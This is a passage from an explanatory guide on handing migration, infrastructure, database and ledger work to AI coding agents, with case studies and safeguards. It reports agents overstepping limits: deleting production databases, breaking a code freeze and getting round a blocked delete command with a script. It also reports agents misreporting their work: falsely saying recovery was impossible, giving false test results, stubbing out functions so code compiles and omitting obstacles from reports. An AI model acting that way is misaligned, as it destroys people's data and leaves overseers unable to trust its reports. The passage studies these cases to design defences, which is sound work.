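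This method works even without a test suite, provided the old program still runs. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes a project for an energy company to move 40,000 lines of a reservoir simulator that had no tests from Fortran 77 to C++. Mistral first built a tool to record the old program's values at points chosen by the client's engineers, then checked that the new code produced the same numbers. On the first attempt, agents on their own wrote working code that still looked like Fortran in C++ syntax, so matching numbers don't show that people will be able to maintain the result. In the end, human reviewers approved each module's design and pull requests. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but the order of work is sensible.

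### What the comparison can miss

Comparing a translated program with the original covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, re-tested the published output of eleven research systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, and found faulty translations from all eleven. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault.

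In one example, the C program computed n(2n − 1) and the Rust version computed n². The two formulas agree when n is 0 or 1, but when n is 3 they give 15 and 9. The released checker considered only 0 and 1, and a flaw in its set-up prevented even that comparison. Testing with many random inputs can miss errors too. One translated compression program had reportedly passed a million random inputs, all at least ten characters long, but it produced no output when given an empty file.

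Some checks also cover only part of the result. Another translated compressor put 5,000 stray zero bytes at the start of every file. Its check missed this because it ran a recovery tool that repaired the damage before the comparison. The same program changed every byte with a value of 128 or more to 255. If a company had compressed its archives with it, reverting to the old program would not have restored them.

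These were research prototypes, some from 2024, so the number of defects is weak evidence about today's agents. How the checks failed is still relevant, because a better model doesn't improve a check that never runs the right input. Hassnain's own tests also missed faults, catching between 20% and 91% of those Hassnain planted in correct translations, depending on the system. The true number of defects is therefore probably higher than 160.

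A recent port of a widely used program had similar gaps. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days to translate more than half a million lines of code. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun. Sumner merged the port after all of Bun's tests passed on every platform, but the team later found and fixed 19 regressions.

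One of the 19 regressions occurred because the translated code put a necessary step inside a kind of check that Rust leaves out of released builds, so the feature worked in development and broke in release. Another came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects reached the new limit, but the tests evidently had not. Nineteen regressions is few for a port of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Still, a company that ported a payment system with the same result would have had 19 faults to find in production.

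Even a complete comparison of outputs doesn't measure speed or memory use, so the Ladybird and Bun teams tested performance separately. Comparing outputs also counts any difference from the old program as an error, so Hassnain had to count one translation as defective for behaving correctly where the original C had a bug. This is the right rule during a migration because other programs may depend on the old behaviour, but the team should list such bugs and fix them afterwards.

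### Running a migration

The first step is to choose a uniform group of repositories, preferably one whose tests run without the owner's help. If the old files are regular enough for a conventional program to convert, the team doesn't need an agent. Bloomberg found that a group of about 20 repositories or fewer didn't justify its own prompts and checks. For groups that small, the team can offer a generated draft and leave the owner to finish it.

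The next step is a pilot on a few cases, including some awkward ones. Sumner started with three of Bun's 1,448 files. If the likely errors appear only in use, the pilot has to continue until the code's owners have deployed the changes and used them for a while. If a pilot of the Python campaign had stopped at the pull request, it would have missed the failures that mattered most.

The team should then fix the checks, adding a rule or correcting an instruction for each failure in the pilot, and rerun the migration instead of patching the output by hand. When Sumner's agents got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, a new rule for the reviewing agents stopped this within hours. Engineers should also test the checks, which they can do by planting known faults in a correct migration and counting how many are caught. Hassnain's survey of 34 systems found this reported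 for only one. Some test inputs should also be kept from the agent, because an agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass may produce code that fails on other inputs.

After that, the team can generate changes in batches no larger than the owners can review. How long errors take to appear also matters. If owners merge 50 changes a day and a fault takes ten working days to appear, 500 merged changes may contain it by then. Waiting ten working days after the first 50 limits the fault to those 50. Waiting makes sense for packaging changes but gains little for build files that the pipeline has already compiled and tested.

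The code's owners should decide whether to merge, because they know how their software behaves in use and will have to repair it if it breaks. Meta, however, now merges some code transformations automatically. Each pull request should state which checks ran and which warnings remain, and owners should be able to edit it directly. For changes that only a deployment can test, Bloomberg plans to let teams request the migration when they are ready to deploy it.

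Finally, the team should stop generating changes when the same error appears in a second repository. A repeated error probably comes from the model, the prompt or a template rather than something peculiar to one codebase, so it may already be in every change. The team should close the open pull requests, search the merged ones for the same error and revert those that have it. It can resume once it has corrected the cause and added a check that catches the error.

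## Changes to live infrastructure and databases

One command on live infrastructure can delete a database, the servers that use it and the network that connects them. Changes to live infrastructure are therefore not safe by default, even when they look routine.

Test and production systems are also easy to confuse, because engineers make them alike. Both use the same tools, commands and table names so that a change tested in one should work in the other. Often the only difference an agent can see is the address in the connection string, the line of text a program uses to find its database. This line usually includes the password too, and many projects keep it in a settings file. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) cites a case in which an agent handling a request about a single field deleted 87 tables. The settings file pointed at production, and the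 tool did not check for this. Madden's company makes Prisma, a tool for managing databases, and the post promotes a new version of it, but Madden is frank about the old version's faults.

### Four accidents

Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025, after he had declared a code freeze. According to Raju, in *Vibe Coding Gone Wrong*, the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it ran destructive commands after a query came back empty. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. The newsletter AI Eng Simplified reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. He might have lost the data for good if he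 had believed this, but he restored it by hand.

Accounts conflict about the December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions under which a person or program acts, and argued that the same thing could happen with any tool or none. It also said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

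The third accident is the best documented, because the person responsible published a timeline. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Claude advised keeping the new site's Terraform files separate from the school's. He combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

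Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the real resources it manages, and Grigorev had left his on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated everything as missing and planned to create it all again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. But he was running Claude in a mode that skips permission checks, so Terraform was already creating them. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

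While Claude was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old state file across. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, where it replaced the new one, and Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, as a simpler way to finish. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command would have removed the duplicates if the new file had still been in place, but with the old one it removed the school's database, network, servers and load balancers, along with the database's automatic backups. AWS still had a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later, including 1,943,200 rows in one table of course answers. The deletion happened because the old, correct state file arrived halfway through the clean-up. Fortune (2026) traces it to the set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake alone would only have produced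 duplicates.

The fourth accident happened in late July 2026, on a personal project. The most detailed account is a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the project's production database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. Claude ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma replays old migrations in a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes first without asking. Claude gave Prisma the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the production database.

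The command reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were gone entirely, because the old migrations that Prisma replayed had never included them. In a Reddit post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer says all this took ten minutes. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other copies but had to rebuild parts of the site.

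Claude was the agent in two of these four cases, but the problem also occurs with other companies' models. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity says an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro emptied a Supabase database while trying to fix an administrator's login.

### Agent error or user error

The two accounts of the Kiro disruption can both be true, because an agent needs a role that permits it to delete an environment, and an overly broad role does no damage until a person or program uses it. Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro decided to delete anything.

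The two explanations point to different remedies. If the fault was the agent's decision, Amazon needs a better model, or a person who approves deletions. GeekWire reports that a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention. If the fault was the role, Amazon needs to narrow it and check how it grants such roles. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production, which fits its own explanation but would also help if the agent's decision was at fault.

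Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but an agent may be more likely to do so. Suppose one role in 50 mistakenly includes permission to delete an environment, and that an engineer repairing a fault would choose to delete the environment once in 10,000 repairs and an agent once in 1,000. Over 10,000 repairs, engineers would cause 0.02 such outages on average and agents 0.2. The outage requires a misconfigured role in both cases, but switching to agents makes it ten times as likely. A company whose overly broad permissions have been harmless for years therefore can't assume that they will stay harmless once agents work under them.

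The figures are invented, but they show why it is better to start with the role. Correcting the role removes the risk from both people and agents, and the correction is easier to verify than a low accident rate.

Grigorev blames himself, not Claude, and Madden blames database tools that make destructive commands too readily available. Madden's explanation fits the July 2026 case well, since few people would expect a command for comparing two designs to erase anything. "User error" fits the DataTalks.Club case, but that explanation does little to prevent a repeat if the only lesson is to be more careful. Grigorev teaches Terraform and still approved the wrong command at eleven at night. He then changed his process so that Claude no longer runs Terraform commands. He reads every plan and types the commands himself.

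### How much better models help

If agents' decisions are part of the cause, better models should cause fewer accidents. OpenAI tests its models in realistic browsing and office environments for problems such as unauthorised transactions, data loss and taking more access than a task needs. In one such evaluation, OpenAI found that moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra cut the rate of unintended outcomes by 89%. The new model's rate was also 74.7% below that of Claude Fable 5.1. Requiring confirmation and adding an automated review of the model's actions improved the results further. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the next models took even fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

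These are large improvements, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how often unintended outcomes still happen. If the older model caused one in 1% of tasks, an 89% reduction leaves 0.11%, or about 1.4 a week for a company that runs 1,300 tasks a week. If the company responded to the better results by giving agents ten times as much work, it would have slightly more unintended outcomes than it had with the older model. The tests may also overstate how safe the models are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

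In two of OpenAI's tests, however, the new models in the same release failed more often than earlier ones to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Grigorev's accident began with a missing file, which he learned about when he asked Claude why the plan was so long. If an agent works around a missing state file and reports only that the deployment succeeded, the person reading the report has no reason to ask about the file. According to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*, Replit's agent even gave false results for its own tests. The person approving a change should therefore read the output of the tool that makes it, rather than the agent's summary.

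### From a draft to an applied change

In the safest arrangement, the agent only drafts the change. A tool then prints what the change would do, a person or a fixed rule approves it, and the change is applied with a separate credential.

The agent needs the files and a test environment to draft a change, but it doesn't need to be able to alter production. Keeping unrelated systems in separate Terraform projects also helps, because a mistake in one then can't delete the other. Claude had advised this, and Grigorev has since separated his.

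Terraform's plan is accurate only if the state file is, so teams keep one shared copy of that file instead of leaving it on somebody's laptop. Grigorev's is now in S3, Amazon's file-storage service. The plan should also run under a credential that can read production but not write to it. In the July 2026 case, the command that erased the database was part of planning, and it would have failed under a read-only credential.

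The plan is most useful when the reader already knows roughly what it should contain. Grigorev saw immediately that a hundred new resources was wrong, but he had no time to act because the changes were already under way. A team can require each request to state in advance how many resources it will add, change and delete, and use an automated check to stop the process if the plan doesn't match those numbers. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone being alert late at night.

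A company can also use fixed rules to decide which plans need a person's approval. A rule might let through a plan that only adds test servers, but require approval for any plan that deletes or replaces a database. Madden describes how Prisma 8 gives each database operation a machine-readable label: additive, widening, data or destructive. Engineers who had to approve everything would soon start approving without reading, so a company could approve most additive changes automatically and send every destructive one to an engineer.

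Approval should apply to a list of named resources, not to a command. Grigorev agreed to "terraform destroy" with an outdated list in mind. Terraform normally prints everything it is about to delete and waits for a person to type "yes", but this command ran with automatic approval. Terraform can also save a plan to a file and later apply exactly that plan, so an approver can be sure that the change they read is the one that will run. It rejects the saved plan if the state has changed in the meantime.

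Finally, an automated pipeline applies the approved plan with a credential that the agent never holds. The agent must also be unable to edit the pipeline or its rules, because it could then approve its own work. Prisma plans a similar service for databases, which would try each migration on a copy of production, take a backup and then run the migration remotely. The agent would hold only a token for requesting migrations. It could still request a harmful migration, so the service would need an approval step. After any change, the team can run the plan again. If the plan still lists something to do, the change stopped partway, even if the agent reported that it finished.

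Not every project needs this much process. Grigorev considered a tool that applies Terraform changes only through a pipeline, but decided it would be overkill for one person to request a change and then approve it himself. For a larger team, he would separate test and production completely.

### Deletion protection and credentials

Deletion protection is a setting that stops a cloud provider from deleting a resource until somebody switches the setting off. Terraform's version is a line in the file that makes it reject any plan that would destroy the resource. Grigorev now uses both. They cost almost nothing, and either would probably have saved the school's database. But an agent that edits Terraform files can remove the line, and an agent with enough permissions can switch off the provider's setting. The permission to switch it off should therefore belong to a credential other than the agent's.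 Deletion protection also protects the database as a whole, not its contents, so it would not have stopped the July 2026 command from dropping tables.

Blocking particular commands is weaker still. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev recalls a post about a user who had blocked the usual command for deleting files. Codex wrote a short Python program that deleted them anyway. The anecdote is second-hand, but the weakness is real, because there are many ways to delete something and a filter catches only some of them. Warnings can also fail. Madden points out that when a database tool refuses to run without a person present, its error message often includes the option that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it.

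A credential that can't reach production can't be used to damage it, even if nobody anticipated the harmful command. The table below gives a judgment on whether each safeguard would have prevented the four accidents.

| Accident | A person reads the planned changes first | Deletion protection | The agent can't write to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Kiro, as the Financial Times reported it | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
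| DataTalks.Club | Yes, if he read the full list | Yes, for the database | Yes |
| July 2026 migration | Probably not, as the command looked harmless | No | Yes |

The option in the last column is the strongest, but it also has the biggest drawback, because an agent without access to production can't repair it in an emergency. A company can still get some help from the agent by letting it read logs and settings and propose a repair for an engineer to run. If the company grants write access, it can limit the credential to one service and leave out permission to delete.

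Credentials should also be short-lived. A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to an agent that finds it in a file a month later. But expiry doesn't prevent mistakes made while the token still works, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A company therefore also needs to give each token narrow permissions, which limit what an agent can do before the token expires.

Many teams have neither. Photoroom runs its agents on developers' laptops, where they can use whatever the developer can, including the tools that control the company's servers. When Photoroom published its post, the agents' settings contained dozens of rules allowing actions and none forbidding them. The company plans to give each agent only the access its current task requires. Until then, it relies more on its checks and on human approval of every pull request.

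### Schema changes that add before they remove

A migration can stop a service even when it is approved and runs in the right place with the right credential. If it locks a table, every request that needs that table has to wait. Photoroom's backend handles about 2,500 requests a second, and some of its tables have billions of rows. If every request needed the same table, a ten-minute lock would hold up about 1.5 million of them. Photoroom has found that a language model will readily write such a migration, so its rules prohibit the usual causes of these locks.

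Photoroom requires migrations to build indexes with the "concurrent" method. An index lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. Building one the ordinary way blocks changes to the table until the work is finished, while the concurrent method is slower but lets changes continue. The database can't run this method inside a transaction, a group of steps that either all succeed or all fail, so the migration must switch transactions off. If the build fails, it can leave a broken index that someone has to remove.

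An ordinary index build only adds to a database, but it can take a service down by locking a table. A company that automatically approves every "additive" change therefore also needs a rule about locks.

Foreign keys follow a similar pattern. They require each reference in one table to match a real row in another, so that every order belongs to an existing customer, for example. Adding one normally makes the database check all existing rows while holding a lock. Photoroom first adds the key in a form that applies only to new and changed rows, then validates the old rows under a lighter lock.

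Removing a column takes the most care. During a deployment, old and new versions of the program often run side by side, and the old one fails if a column it uses disappears. Photoroom blocks the standard command for removing a field in Django, the web framework it uses. Developers must instead use one that updates the program's description of the database separately from the database itself, so they can remove the field from the code first and leave the column in place until nothing uses it.

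Suppose a company wants to replace a column of phone numbers typed in any format with one in a standard international format. An agent can write the change in stages:

1. Add an empty column for the new format, which the existing program ignores.
2. Deploy code that writes each new or edited number to both columns.
3. Convert the old numbers in small batches.
4. Compare the two columns, then deploy code that reads the new one.
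5. After a waiting period, stop writing to the old column and delete it.

The original numbers still exist until the deletion in the fifth stage, so if the conversion mishandles extensions, engineers can correct it and run it again. A single migration that converted the numbers in place would have overwritten the originals, which engineers need to find and repair such errors.

The third stage is a backfill, which fills in data for existing rows. Photoroom keeps backfills out of migrations and runs them as separate commands, with batches, a progress log and a trial mode that changes nothing. Splitting a billion rows into batches of 10,000 gives 100,000 batches, which take about 14 hours at half a second each. That is slow, but an engineer who spots an error after ten batches can stop the job with 100,000 rows affected instead of a billion.

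An automated check can enforce most of these rules because the forbidden operations have recognisable names. But it can't determine whether anyone still needs the old phone numbers. The final deletion should therefore have its own pull request, which an engineer approves after confirming that no program or report has read the column during the waiting period.

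## Work on financial ledgers

A well-designed ledger avoids the problem of the deleted phone numbers because nobody deletes anything from it. Accountants correct a wrong entry by adding another, and the original stays in the record. The danger is that a wrong entry can look just like a right one, and people may not check it until the end of the month.

### An error that balances

*Financial Accounting*, a guide for programmers by the ledger database company TigerBeetle, explains that the effect of a debit or credit in double entry depends on the type of account, so neither is inherently good or bad. A debit increases an asset, such as cash, or an expense. A credit increases a liability (something the company owes), income, or the owners' stake. A company that borrows $100 debits cash and credits its loans, and both accounts go up by $100.

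Suppose a customer pays $49.99 for a subscription. The company's program charges the card and posts the payment to the ledger, but a network fault prevents the confirmation from arriving, so the program tries again. The card processor detects the repeated request and takes the money only once, but the ledger records both attempts.

| | Debit to cash | Credit to income | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
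| First attempt | $49.99 | $49.99 | $49.99 |
| Retry | $49.99 | $49.99 | nothing |
| Total | $99.98 | $99.98 | $49.99 |

If a ledger records a $49.99 payment twice, debits still equal credits, so the ledger's built-in check passes. Only reconciliation with the bank statement reveals the extra $49.99. Even that would fail if the processor had charged the card twice, because both records would show $99.98. Accountants would have to compare payments with orders or learn of the error from a customer complaint.

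Programmers usually prevent duplicates by giving each payment a unique identifier and making the ledger reject a second posting with the same identifier. But if an agent moves the line that creates the identifier into the loop that retries the payment, every attempt gets a new identifier and the ledger accepts them all. A test in which the first attempt always succeeds would still pass. If one payment in 1,000 needed a retry, ten million payments of $49.99 would produce 10,000 duplicates and about $500,000 of income that doesn't exist.

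Rounding errors are harder to notice because each transaction is off by no more than a cent, so reading individual invoices won't reveal the problem. Code that always rounds fractions of a cent up adds an average of about half a cent to each transaction, or about $50,000 over ten million transactions. If the code rounds to the nearest cent instead, the errors go both ways and mostly cancel, typically leaving a difference of about $9 over the same ten million transactions.

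### Late discovery and legal duties

Many companies reconcile their accounts monthly, so by the time someone finds the duplicates, the false income may already be in a sales report, a tax payment and figures sent to the bank. Correcting the ledger doesn't correct any of these. If the company has published its results, it may have to restate them. This delay is the best reason for keeping agents out of ledgers, because an agent can make many more changes before anyone discovers the first bad one.

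The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, applies mainly to companies whose shares or bonds trade publicly in the US. It requires the chief executive and the finance chief to personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Every year, management must also assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep the published accounts accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor must examine those controls too.

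SOX covers the controls on programs that produce a company's accounts, though it doesn't say who or what may write the software. An auditor may therefore pick a sample of changes and ask who requested, tested, approved and deployed each one. A company that can't answer has a gap in its controls, even if every change was correct. If the gap leaves a reasonable possibility that an error large enough to matter to investors would go undetected, the company has a "material weakness" and must disclose it. This helps explain why Meta, which merges some changes without a human reviewer, doesn't do so for code that falls under SOX. Most of the Act doesn't apply to private companies, but they still owe accurate records to the tax authorities and usually to their lenders.

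One of the most common controls is separation of duties, which means nobody can both carry out a transaction and approve it. If one clerk can add suppliers and approve payments to them, she can invent a supplier and pay herself. In software, the equivalent rule is that whoever writes a change can't approve it or put it into production alone.

When an agent writes the code, it is less obvious who the author is. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to change how the ledger posts refunds, then approves the pull request himself. Although the agent wrote the change and a person approved it, the engineer controlled both steps. He could have told the agent to send a few cents of every refund to his own account. The company should therefore treat him as the author and require somebody else's approval. Adding a second agent as the reviewer doesn't separate the duties if the same engineer can edit that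 agent's instructions.

The agent also needs its own login, without permission to approve changes. If it works under an engineer's login, the records can't show which of them did what, and an agent with access to two engineers' accounts could approve its own work. At Stripe, the engineer who started the agent checks the finished code, opens the pull request and asks another engineer to review it, which keeps the roles separate without much extra effort.

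### How well models keep books

These duties matter more because models have done badly in bookkeeping tests. The research company Penrose built one test, AccountingBench, from a year of real records from a software business with millions of dollars in revenue. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were usually within 1% of a human accountant's balances after the first month. Later in the year, their balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before interpreting the source data correctly, then tried to correct them, failed and stopped. The errors accumulated because each month starts from the previous month's closing balances.

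Those models are more than a year old. Newer tests use stronger models but cover only a single month or reporting period, so they can't show whether the errors still build up. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks at ten fictional companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. The designers picked tasks that earlier models found hard, so the tested models would probably do better at routine bookkeeping. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now gives a top score of 71.5%, but on 100 tasks instead of 160, so it's hard to tell how much the models have improved.

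The models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted donations because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. In another task, two models from different companies posted the same wrong cost figure, taken from the same source. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a further pattern in which a model correctly identifies a discrepancy but leaves it out of the final entry.

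A sample task from the same project shows how a reconciliation can pass when the books are wrong. A law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as its own expense, when it should have recorded them as money advanced on a client's behalf. The fees were missing from two records of client advances, so both stood at zero. Muse Spark 1.1 compared these records, found that they matched, and concluded that the ledger needed no correction.

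Models also do poorly at arithmetic that ordinary software does perfectly. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts, and asked for the accounting entries and a final balance sheet. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. The researchers then ran each model's entries through a conventional ledger program. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the correct balance sheet 47% of the time, but its own balance sheet was correct only 7% of the time. In many cases, it had recorded the right amounts but added them up wrongly.

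When the researchers showed models where their totals differed from the ledger program's, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. Smaller models then became worse at noticing contradictions between documents, perhaps because they concentrated on making the totals agree. The researchers did not test the strongest models, so today's agents would probably score higher. Even so, there is little reason to have any model do sums that a program can do.

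A person working with AI can get much better results than these. Public Accountant also cites a Stanford and MIT study in which accountants who used AI tools finished their month-end work 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality.

Keeping books is also a different job from writing the software that keeps them. A model that enters transactions one by one can make a new mistake each time, while a program treats the same input the same way every time, and engineers can test it before anyone relies on it. But if the agent that wrote the program misunderstood an accounting rule, the program will repeat the error. For example, code that counts a full year's subscription as earned on the day the customer pays will misstate the income from every annual customer.

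### The case for delegating ledger code

Accounting has exact rules, and engineers can turn many of them into tests:

- Each transaction's debits equal its credits.
- Posting the same payment twice has the same effect as posting it once.
- A payment followed by a full reversal leaves every balance where it started.
- The parts of a split bill add up to the whole. Three shares of $33.33 make only $99.99, so code that splits $100 must put the last cent somewhere.

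A computer can test these rules on millions of random sequences of payments, retries and refunds. No such test exists for a request like "make the settings page easier to use", so an agent's mistakes there are more likely to go unnoticed, although they usually do less harm. By this argument, ledger code may be safer to delegate than much of the loosely specified work that companies already give to agents.

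*TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, a report by the outside testing firm Jepsen, describes how TigerBeetle tests its database with a program that simulates a whole cluster of machines, including their clocks, disks and network. The simulator corrupts data, loses some messages and delivers others in the wrong order. Its operations are random but repeatable, so engineers can reproduce a failure exactly. According to TigerBeetle's *A Descent Into the Vörtex* (2025), the company also runs tests of up to 100 billion transactions and leaves more than 6,000 assertions (checks for conditions that should always hold) switched on in production. It has since added tests that are deliberately not repeatable, to find faults that the simulation misses.

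These methods would work equally well on code written by an agent. But they test the database, and most companies would ask agents to change the program that controls what the database receives. Even a flawless database will store the $49.99 payment twice if the program sends it under two identifiers.

A ledger's history also makes mistakes easier to repair. TigerBeetle's *Correcting Transfers* gives an example in which a program moves 10,000 from one account to a second and 50 to a third, but both amounts should have been 10% lower. The original entries stay unchanged, and two new entries send back 1,000 and 5. If those are also wrong, further entries can correct them. The ledger keeps the mistake, the correction and the time of each. This is much better than a migration that overwrites old values, but it repairs only the record. If the company has already paid out the extra 1,000 in cash,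 it still has to get the money back.

Not every company has a ledger like this. TigerBeetle's *Debit/Credit* reports that Uber began moving its payment platform to double entry in 2018, a two-year project for 40 engineers. If a company keeps balances in an ordinary table that programs overwrite, a bad change destroys the earlier figures, and most of the case for delegating the work to an agent no longer holds.

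This case is also weak because exact rules cover only part of accounting. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted errors in 30 sets of books for fictional Brazilian companies. Each set contained one error that a fixed rule could detect, such as a duplicated posting, and one that called for judgment, such as a personal expense recorded as a business cost. A conventional rule-checking program found 28 of the 30 errors of the first kind and none of the second. The best agent found 58% of each kind, even though it could run the rule checks itself. In many runs, the agents had read a file that revealed the types of error, so their real ability was probably lower.

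The same study priced each missed error by the expected fine and each false alarm by the time spent investigating it. The agent's mistakes cost an average of 12,331 reais per set of books and the program's cost 9,140, although chance could explain that gap. Combining their findings reduced the cost to 5,073 reais. But in a later round with better rules, adding an agent's findings caught 9 more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. The model was more useful when it only transcribed scanned documents and the rules did the checking. These results are exploratory, but like the bookkeeping tests, they suggest that rules do better on anything they cover and that an agent helps most with errors outside them.

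The rules can also be too narrow. When Theodoro and Theodoro changed a delivery date to a format that spelled out the month, the program missed all 15 affected errors, but an agent found every one. A programmer could fix this by adding the new format to the rule. This suggests having agents write and extend the rules, and running the rules as ordinary code.

### Payments code outside the ledger

Stripe, whose code handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year, used isolated agents to write the 1,300 human-reviewed pull requests a week mentioned earlier. If an agent's change fails the tests, the agent gets one more attempt before Stripe hands the work back to an engineer.

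TigerBeetle reports that Stripe records its payments in an internal double-entry system with a log that nobody can alter. Stripe doesn't say whether its agents have changed that system. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* reports that the agents do best on well-defined jobs such as configuration changes, dependency upgrades and minor refactoring. The 1,300 pull requests therefore show that a payments company can delegate a lot of work to agents, but they don't show that Stripe has delegated work on its ledger.

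A configuration change can also cause large losses. In February 2026, a faulty price setting cost Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform, about $1.8 million. Borrowers on such platforms put up one currency as security for a loan in another. If the security becomes worth too little, anyone may repay part of the loan and take the security at its listed price. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a pull request that Claude Opus 4.6 co-wrote made the platform value a coin called cbETH at $1.12. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* puts its market price at around $2,200. Bots and people took 1,096 of the coins from borrowers, which left Moonwell with loans that nobody would repay.

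The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the loss to the AI's code. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism, noting that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million to a mispriced asset three months earlier, so its price checks were probably weak regardless of who wrote the code. An automatic rule that paused lending whenever a price suddenly fell by more than half would have caught this drop of 99.95%. It would sometimes pause lending during a real crash, but the platform could decide in advance whether that was acceptable.

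The faulty code supplied a price but did not itself post ledger entries. A company that bars agents from the ledger but lets them edit prices, exchange rates or tax rates could suffer the same kind of loss. Debits would still equal credits, because both sides of each entry would use the same wrong number.

### What to hand over first

The safest way to start is to give an agent read-only access to a copy of the ledger. It can then trace how a balance arose or explain why two reports differ. It may give a wrong answer, and the company must still protect customers' data, but it can't alter an entry.

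Tests come next. An accountant writes down the policy, for example that a refund must reverse the tax as well as the price, and the agent turns the policy into tests before seeing the posting code. A faulty test wastes time or gives false confidence, but it doesn't move money. Engineers can check the tests by adding faults to the code, such as the misplaced payment identifier, and seeing whether any test fails.

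Agents can build reconciliation tools. The consultancy BCG recommends leaving the systems that produce the published accounts as they are and using agents to write tools that sit on top of them. In its example, a group of companies has to match what each subsidiary owes the others. An agent writes a script that collects the transactions, matches them by amount and trading partner, and lists the exceptions, largest first. Analysts resolve the exceptions, and the entries stay in the general ledger, the company's main set of accounts. BCG adds that conventional database code matches large volumes far more efficiently than agents do, so agents should handle only the exceptions.

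A reconciliation tool can still do harm if it hides an error. Suppose the script checks only that each ledger entry has some bank payment of the same amount. Both copies of the $49.99 entry will match the same line on the bank statement, and the duplicate will not appear in the list of exceptions. The script has to match each bank line to only one ledger entry. BCG also warns about "shadow code", undocumented scripts that nobody oversees, so each tool needs a named owner and a place in the shared code.

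Parallel running is the first step in which an agent's posting code handles real transactions. The old and new versions process the same payments, but only the old version's entries count. The new version writes to a separate copy of the ledger and has no credentials for charging cards or sending money, since the trial could otherwise cause the duplicates it is meant to detect. A program then compares the two sets of entries one by one, because two $20 errors in opposite directions would leave the totals unchanged.

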